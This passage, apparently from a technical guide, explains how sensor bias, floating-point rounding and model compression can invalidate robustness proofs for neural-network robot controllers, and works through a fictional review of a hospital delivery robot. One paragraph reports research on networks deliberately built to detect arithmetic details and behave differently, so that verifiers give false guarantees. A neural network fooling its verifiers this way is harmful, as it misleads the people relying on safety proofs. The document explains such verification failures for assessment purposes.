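Suppose one occupied cell always reads 1.5 too low. Its readings average −0.5 instead of +1, and each scan adds about 0.7 to the evidence that the cell is free. Repeated scans average out random noise, but the effect of a constant error grows with each scan, so after about 22 scans the robot accepts a wall as open floor.

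In 324 runs where the noise matched the assumptions, the robot reached its goal every time without a collision. It needed 123 scans per run, compared with 224 for a robot that always took four scans before moving. Korchi and Waga then tried two harder conditions, with 54 runs each:

| Sensor error | Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Stopped or failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger independent noise | Evidence rule | 40 | 0 | 14 |
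| Stronger independent noise | Four scans | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent bias | Evidence rule | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Persistent bias | Four scans | 30 | 7 | 17 |

With persistent bias, the 5% guarantee no longer applied. The lack of collisions is not evidence that it still held, because the robot aborted every run, usually when it could not confirm that the next cells were free. With stronger independent noise, the guarantee was still valid, but it did not cover whether the robot would reach its destination.

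A reviewer can check for bias by placing the robot at 20 known distances from a wall and averaging 100 readings at each. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 4 mm, the averages should be within about 1 mm of the true distances. If some averages are off by 10 mm, that 10 mm is bias, and the perturbation limit has to include all of it.

### Rounding errors and compressed models

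Computers round numbers, so the network on the robot is not exactly the one in the proof. For example, in the 32-bit format that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1 (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). The result also depends on the order of additions, which can vary between runs on a graphics processor.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the number format or the order of additions and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested gave wrong guarantees for these networks. Such sabotage is a concern if the network comes from an untrusted source. In a network that hasn't been sabotaged, rounding probably changes the scores only slightly, but that can still matter near the threshold, where the margin is close to zero.

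Rounding can also make a verifier's result wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness results for a trained network. Le and Cao cite a more recent benchmark for rounding errors on which 3% of verifiers' results were wrong.

Until this year, the annual verification competition accepted counterexamples that were slightly outside the allowed range, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to meet the limits exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earns points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that reports a proof. A reviewer can also run the supplier's verifier on the competition's 100 problems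 with known answers, half of which have counterexamples.

One protection against rounding error is to require a proven margin above zero. If rounding can change each score by at most 0.001, a proven margin above 0.002 is enough. The 0.001 has to come from an analysis of the robot's arithmetic, because a few test runs may miss the largest error.

Compression changes a network much more than rounding does. Suppose the two-sensor robot's software stores the weight for the left reading as 1.9 instead of 2. With 1.0 m of clearance on the left and 0.6 m on the right, the scores are 1.9 and 1.2, so the robot still turns left. But the margin between the scores falls to 0.7 and shrinks by 3.9 for each metre of error, which lowers the threshold from 0.20 m to 0.18 m. A valid certificate for 0.19 m on the original network would therefore not hold for the compressed one.

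Success rates are unlikely to reveal a change to the model. Peng and colleagues measured a success rate of 64.7% for the full version of AwareVLN and 65.2% for a version that stores weights in 4 bits, but the two versions' decisions and thresholds could still differ. The supplier should certify the exact file that runs on the robot. If the certificate is for a smoothed policy, the robot has to run the smoothed policy.

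### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of the methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. Part 2 sets no numerical threshold, so the user must choose the input range and the result to prove.

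The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate, then to verify that the trained model is stable under small input changes and robust in adverse conditions. They also have to check that converting the model for its final hardware has not made it less stable or robust. The paper sets no general numerical threshold. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

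A supplier that follows either document therefore still has to justify its own perturbation limits.

### A worked review

Suppose a hospital is considering a delivery robot with the seven-beam lidar and small network specified earlier. In this fictional example, the supplier reports a certified radius of at least 1 for 94% of 1,000 observations. A radius of 1 covers all errors up to their specified limits.

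The reviewer first checks whether the robot reacts to real obstacles. She takes 50 certified observations in which the robot moves forward. She then returns to the same places and puts a box just in front of it. The robot still tries to move forward in four of the 50 cases, and a larger certified radius would not correct this fault.

She then divides the observations by place:

| Place | Observations | Certified | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
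|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | 900 | 885 | 10 | 5 |
| Junctions | 100 | 55 | 30 | 15 |

The 94% comes mostly from corridors, where the robot has little to decide. If junction decisions are independent, the chance that all ten on a ten-junction route have a certificate is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.3%. Even if every unsettled case turned out to be safe, that chance would be about 3%.

When asked, the supplier says it trained five networks, with certified shares of 94%, 83%, 78%, 71% and 64%, and chose the best. The proofs for that network are still valid. But the supplier plans to retrain it every year, so the average of 78% is a better guide to what the next version will achieve.

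Next, the reviewer measures the lidar against known distances. She finds a constant error of up to 20 mm and random scatter with a standard deviation of 4 mm. Covering the scatter on all seven beams in 95% of scans takes 2.7 standard deviations, or about 11 mm. Added to the constant error, this means the close-range limit should be 31 mm instead of 25 mm.

Finally, she finds that the robot runs an 8-bit copy of the network, while the proofs are for the 32-bit original. The two versions choose different actions on six of the 1,000 saved observations.

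The report therefore supports only the claim that the original network keeps its action in 98% of the sampled corridor observations, as long as close-range lidar errors stay within 25 mm and the other errors stay within their limits. It does not establish how the robot will behave at junctions, or how the installed copy will behave anywhere.

The reviewer rejects the robot for now and asks the supplier to retrain the network so that the robot stops for the box. She also asks the supplier to install the 32-bit version, since compressing a network with 32 ReLU units saves almost nothing. The supplier then has to repeat the proofs with the 31 mm limit on 500 new junction observations. At two queries per observation and about 5 seconds per query, this would take less than an hour and a half.
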